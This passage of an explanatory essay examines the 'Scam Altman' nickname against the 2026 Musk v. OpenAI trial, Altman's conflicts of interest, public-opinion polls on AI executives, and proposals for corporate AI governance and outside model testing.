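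In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was planning to give Altman equity for the first time, and Bloomberg reported discussion of a 7% stake, which would have been worth over $10 billion. Altman told staff that there were no plans to give him a giant stake, and according to press reports at the time, he received no equity in the restructuring of October 2025. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake is worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). On the known figures, a complaint that OpenAI's leaders became rich from a charity fits Brockman much better than Altman, although many start-up founders hold large stakes and owning one is not evidence of wrongdoing.

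Altman's other investments raise a different problem, conflicts of interest. The OpenAI Files, published in June 2025 by two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, collected public documents and press reports about them. Altman was, for example, a large shareholder in Reddit. When Reddit announced a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024, its share price jumped, and his holding reportedly gained about $50 million. OpenAI said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and that its independent directors had approved the deal. Asked at the trial about his stakes in Cerebras and Helion, Altman said that he had disclosed his conflicts and stepped aside.

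That is the usual way to handle a conflict of interest, and if he followed it he did nothing improper. But it is hard for outsiders to check whether he did. A chief executive who owns no equity in his own company but has stakes in its suppliers and partners can profit from its spending even when the company loses money. Altman's outside holdings considerably weaken the argument, often made by his supporters, that his lack of equity suggests he isn't in it for the money.

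The OpenAI Files also alleged that OpenAI had quietly changed its rules so that the profit caps would rise by 20% a year, while it continued to take credit for having them. At that rate, a cap doubles roughly every four years and is almost 1,500 times as high after 40 years. If the allegation is right, the nonprofit's claim to profits above the caps was already shrinking before the restructuring abolished the caps. In his May 2025 letter, Altman defended removing the caps but did not address the alleged earlier change.

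### Musk's case and OpenAI's defence

Musk told the jury his case was very simple: "it's not OK to steal a charity." He said he had given OpenAI money, time and the use of his reputation on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit, and that Altman and Brockman had turned it into a business without his knowledge. Molo, his lead lawyer, compared the company to a museum gift shop that had taken over the museum and was selling the Picassos, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Molo also questioned Brockman about a private journal from OpenAI's early days, in which Brockman had written that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out.

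Musk asked the court to remove Altman from the board and unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure. His damages expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, and that money would have gone to OpenAI's charitable arm, not Musk.

OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had known this and had wanted a for-profit himself. Altman testified that Musk had first demanded 90% of the planned company and later a majority, DW reported. Musk's co-founders said that when they refused, he stopped funding OpenAI and abandoned it, expecting it to fail, and that he sued only after it had succeeded. Altman said that one reason for founding OpenAI was the belief that no single person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are".

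Musk's own testimony helped OpenAI. The Daily Journal reported that he told the jury he left after the others decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of the equity. Because he bargained over his share of a for-profit, he is badly placed to argue that creating one was in itself a betrayal. His February 2025 bid for the nonprofit's assets makes his motives look even more doubtful. But his claim could still be true even if his motives were bad, and the public's interest in the charity does not depend on how he behaved.

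The legal dispute was narrower than the slogan. Musk had to show first that his dealings with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, meaning that he gave the money for a specific charitable purpose and they accepted it on those terms. He then had to show that they broke the trust. OpenAI argued that the donations were unconditional, in which case it was free to spend the money on its work. In April 2025, the office of California's attorney general, Bonta, had turned down Musk's application to become a relator, a private person who sues on the attorney general's behalf, according to OpenAI's court filing *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

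Musk had also accused OpenAI's leaders of fraud. In May 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers threw out several of his claims, including false advertising, but let the fraud claims continue. A year later the fraud claims were no longer in the case. The jury considered only breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else), and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach.

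The word "scam" implies fraud, which requires a deliberate falsehood that someone relied on. People can break a charitable trust without lying to anyone, for example by spending the money on something else because they honestly believe they are allowed to. So even if Musk had won completely in May 2026, the verdict would not have established that Altman had scammed him.

### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

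The charitable trust claim had a three-year deadline, and Musk filed the case in federal court on 5 August 2024, so he needed a wrong that he could not reasonably have discovered before early August 2021. His lawyers argued that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 had removed the profit caps, and that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until then. (OpenAI still described itself as a capped-profit company in 2025.) OpenAI replied that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit had existed since 2019. The judge had twice declined to settle the question herself because the facts were in dispute, and her *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) left it to the jury.

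Both sides overstated the verdict. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that Musk called it a "calendar technicality" and wrote that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen the charity. That is wrong, because the verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and never found that anybody had stolen anything. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, said the decision was "substantive" and that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". He had a point about one of those stories, because the jury did not accept Musk's claim that he could not have known of the breach until 2023. This makes it harder to believe that OpenAI's leaders hid their plans from him.

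The jury found that Musk sued too late, so it did not decide whether his gifts created a charitable trust, whether Altman or Brockman broke it, or whether either of them was unjustly enriched. Altman is not liable to Musk on these claims, but the case does not establish that he is a thief or that the charity was treated properly.

### The appeal and the share offering

Musk said the same week that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the outcome set "a precedent to loot charities". *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026)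 reported that by late May Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case about his antitrust claims, which the jury had not heard. Appeals in the Ninth Circuit commonly take a year or more, and whether anyone broke a charitable trust remains undecided as of December 2026.

The verdict removed one obstacle to selling OpenAI's shares to the public. In June the company announced that it had filed confidentially for an offering (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). By the end of that month it was reportedly considering a delay until 2027 because Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion (Dina (2026), *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September Altman confirmed the delay but gave another reason. "I would say not 2026," he told Fortune, explaining that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and on working with governments,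 and that this was an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Ma (2026), *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

The offering should at least reveal what equity Altman holds. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to publish a prospectus that states the chief executive's stake and describes significant business dealings in which he has a personal interest. OpenAI can keep its draft confidential until shortly before it starts marketing the shares to investors.

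## What does the insult show about distrust of the people who run AI companies?

The insult by itself shows very little, because nearly all the documented uses come from Musk, a rival with his own reasons to attack Altman. Surveys are better evidence. More Americans dislike Altman than like him, but many have no opinion, and young adults trust him slightly more than they trust most other AI executives. People distrust the industry as a whole, and some of Altman's critics have concluded that nobody should have to rely on one executive's honesty.

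### Surveys and the jury pool

Musk controls X, so it is hard to interpret how widely the nickname spreads there. When he posted it on the morning of jury selection in April 2026, he also appeared to be pushing a post about the New Yorker investigation into many users' feeds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026). View counts don't measure how many people agree with a message, and high ones may reflect Musk's ability to spread it.

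At least four pollsters have asked Americans about Altman by name, though none of the four asked about the nickname. In December 2025 the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,800 registered voters for their "overall opinion of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman"; 26% were favourable, 30% were unfavourable and 44% had no opinion. The gap between favourable and unfavourable was barely larger than the sampling error. The same voters were much harsher about Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom 34% viewed favourably and 49% unfavourably.

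Those figures come from Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026). Tech Oversight is one of the two watchdog groups behind the OpenAI Files, so it is not a neutral publisher. Before the question about Altman, respondents had answered seven questions about AI's effects, five of them about harms, which may have made their answers about him more negative.

Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) found a wider gap in a survey of 2,000 US adults on 21–23 April 2026. Of those surveyed, 18% had a favourable opinion of Altman and 28% an unfavourable one, while 24% were neutral and 31% did not know who he was. The result is not directly comparable with the December poll, which covered only registered voters and offered no neutral answer. The wider gap therefore isn't good evidence that the New Yorker article, published earlier in April, hurt him. YouGov's undated *Sam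 Altman* reports similar ratings: 57% had heard of him, 16% liked him and 26% disliked him.

Young adults seem much more hostile. CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" In the results, published in August 2026, 69% said they did not trust Altman (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*). But at least 65% distrusted each of the nine executives in the poll, and Altman was the second most trusted, at 31%. TechSpot reported that 35% trusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft, 30% trusted Musk and 24% trusted Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

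Altman's two figures add up to 100%, so the poll apparently didn't offer "don't know" as an answer. Some respondents who said they didn't trust him may never have heard of him. This probably affects Amodei's score even more, because he is less famous.

Surveys about AI companies also suggest that the distrust is general. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that more people distrust than trust AI companies to use AI responsibly, giving them a net score of −14. Large technology companies scored −18 and news organisations −22. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years, especially among young adults, who had become more sceptical of how businesses use it.

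Opinions of OpenAI also differ by political party. Axios (2026) reported that the company's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026. Altman's record is the same for both groups, so their opinions of his company must partly depend on something other than that record.

The jury pool was a tiny, unrepresentative sample, but its members had to explain their views to a judge. Judge Gonzalez Rogers and the lawyers questioned 40 people from the San Francisco Bay Area for five hours. Most had negative or neutral opinions of both Musk and Altman, and some were especially hostile to Musk because of his work for the Trump administration. The judge dismissed one man because he could not put aside his feelings about Musk. "The reality is that people don't like him," she said of Musk, noting that many don't like Altman either.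 About 25 protesters gathered outside the courthouse for an event called "Everyone Sucks Here", Bloomberg Government reported.

### The argument for moral stigma

Some people who fear advanced AI think it would be useful to direct this general distrust at Altman. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller made that case in May 2024 in *A tale of two Sams*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of the movement's best-known donors, and his fraud had badly embarrassed it. Miller (2024) called Altman manipulative and deceptive and urged members not to repeat their mistake with Bankman-Fried by staying quiet about Altman. He cited the exit agreements and the collapse of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling very capable AI.

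Miller wrote that the evidence against Altman was "at least as compelling" as the evidence against Bankman-Fried before his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. The comparison is limited to what outsiders could have known before November 2022, and doesn't extend to the fraud that a jury later found. No court has found that Altman committed fraud. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that he described himself at the trial as an "honest and trustworthy businessperson".

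Miller explained the purpose of stigma in the comments under his post. He thought AI was becoming more capable much faster than researchers were learning to make it safe, and that asking companies to slow down would not work. He compared it to asking Cargill, a huge meat producer, to cut back on chicken until it found kinder ways to raise and slaughter the birds. But he thought the public and politicians might slow the industry down if they came to see all of it as shameful. Altman's scandals made him an easy person to start with. Miller conceded that stigma was a "powerful but blunt instrument".

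Several commenters objected. One agreed that Altman was a ruthless businessman but thought people could still make deals with him, as long as they did not trust him absolutely. Another feared that open hostility would make AI companies cut their ties with safety researchers and so bring about the outcome Miller wanted to avoid. Miller said he didn't much care about those ties. One person who supported him argued that if investors and business partners came to see OpenAI as toxic, its rivals would have a reason to improve their governance.

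The strongest objection to Miller's argument was that Altman's behaviour is no evidence about Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Miller replied that any company still trying to build AGI was no more ethical than OpenAI. So his case does not really depend on whether Altman is honest, since he would also want to stigmatise an honest chief executive who was building AGI. Readers who share his view of the danger may accept that, but it gives them no reason to think Altman is worse than his competitors.

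Shame has changed OpenAI's behaviour at least once, when the company dropped the non-disparagement clauses in its exit agreements soon after Vox exposed the agreements. But Vox had documents showing a specific practice that OpenAI could end, while a nickname doesn't specify anything for the company to change.

*Sam Altman gives me bad vibes*, a more cautious post on the same forum, said it relied mostly on rumour and inference. It argued that Altman's integrity affects how much weight people should give his public statements about AI safety. That is reasonable, because outsiders often cannot check those statements. Its examples included Worldcoin and a deal in which Microsoft agreed to buy future electricity from Helion, a company Altman had invested in. It also alleged that he used inside knowledge of OpenAI's customers to choose his investments. Altman told the court that he had disclosed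 his conflicts of interest.

Commenters criticised the post even though it was tentative. One of them could not understand the examples without more explanation. Another said that anyone who makes allegations must make them clearly and in good faith, and that the post did neither. Both criticisms apply more strongly to a two-word insult, which gives no examples and no warning about weak evidence.

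After attacks on his home in April 2026, Altman made a public statement, and the debate about hostile language toward AI executives became more serious. There is no good evidence that the nickname contributed to the attacks, but the attacks are still a reason to be careful with Miller's strategy, because someone who tries to make a person an object of public disgust cannot control what others do with that disgust. A specific accusation can also make people angry, but it at least gives them something to investigate or put right.

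### One man's character or the rules for everyone

The main weakness of "Scam Altman" as criticism is that nobody can check it. Murati's testimony that Altman misled her about a safety review, by contrast, can be compared with what OpenAI's lawyers remember. The nickname also invites accusations in return, as in the exchange over Apple's lawsuit in July 2026.

The nickname also makes the control of AI seem like a question about one man's character. If Altman resigned, his successor would inherit the same powers and pressure to raise money. After the verdict, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the trial was a reminder of how much AI's future depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures and their personal rivalries", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

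Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, developed this argument in a Fortune commentary, "AI safety cannot be one man's job" (2026). He wrote that Musk and Altman were both offering the public their "personal stewardship", and that "Good intentions are not a governance structure." He wants companies to set safety policies through a documented process, naming the people who decide and giving reasons. Senior officers would be accountable when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, and the company would report audits of its own compliance to an independent board committee. Courts would judge whether the company had followed a serious process, as they do when a board sells a company, not what AI should be allowed to do.

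This would give critics something more useful to argue about than Altman's personality, but it may not be enough. Gadinis says that capital won in his main example, the 2023 firing, and a board committee with better procedures could lose to the same investors and employees.

Toner and McCauley, who voted to fire Altman, drew on that experience to argue in The Economist in May 2024 that governments must step in because the pressure to make profits is too strong for AI companies to be trusted to regulate themselves. Gadinis, by contrast, thinks legislators are too slow to write the rules themselves. The former directors better explain why OpenAI's board failed. But Gadinis is right that Congress may take years to act, and better procedures could help in the meantime.

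Marcus has attacked Altman's honesty for years, but even he reached a conclusion about oversight. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus (2026) asked readers whether they would want Altman to decide "unilaterally" on releasing a model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack, and he called for outside review of Altman's decisions. The same question could equally be asked about any other executive.

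Honesty still matters, because directors and regulators depend on what executives tell them, and a chief executive who misleads them can defeat a well-designed process. This is why the former directors' complaints about Altman's candour matter more than the nickname. But people's trust in an executive is a poor guide to how his company behaves. Young adults trusted Altman more than Amodei, yet Amodei's company, Anthropic, received the highest overall grade for safety practices in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). OpenAI led in risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers. Musk's xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade.

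### Outside assessors

Outside testing is one way to rely less on an executive's word, because an assessor who can examine a model directly does not have to believe what Altman says about it. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that independent assessments help to confirm its safety claims and "protect against blind spots".

The assessor still has to be free to publish what it finds. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it. OpenAI gave METR access to the finished model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its public report. METR disclosed this at the top of the report.

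Outside testing also covers only part of what Altman's critics complain about. Assessors may find out whether a model is dangerous or its safeguards work, but they are much less likely to learn what he told one director about another, or whether he really stepped aside when OpenAI did business with a company he had invested in.
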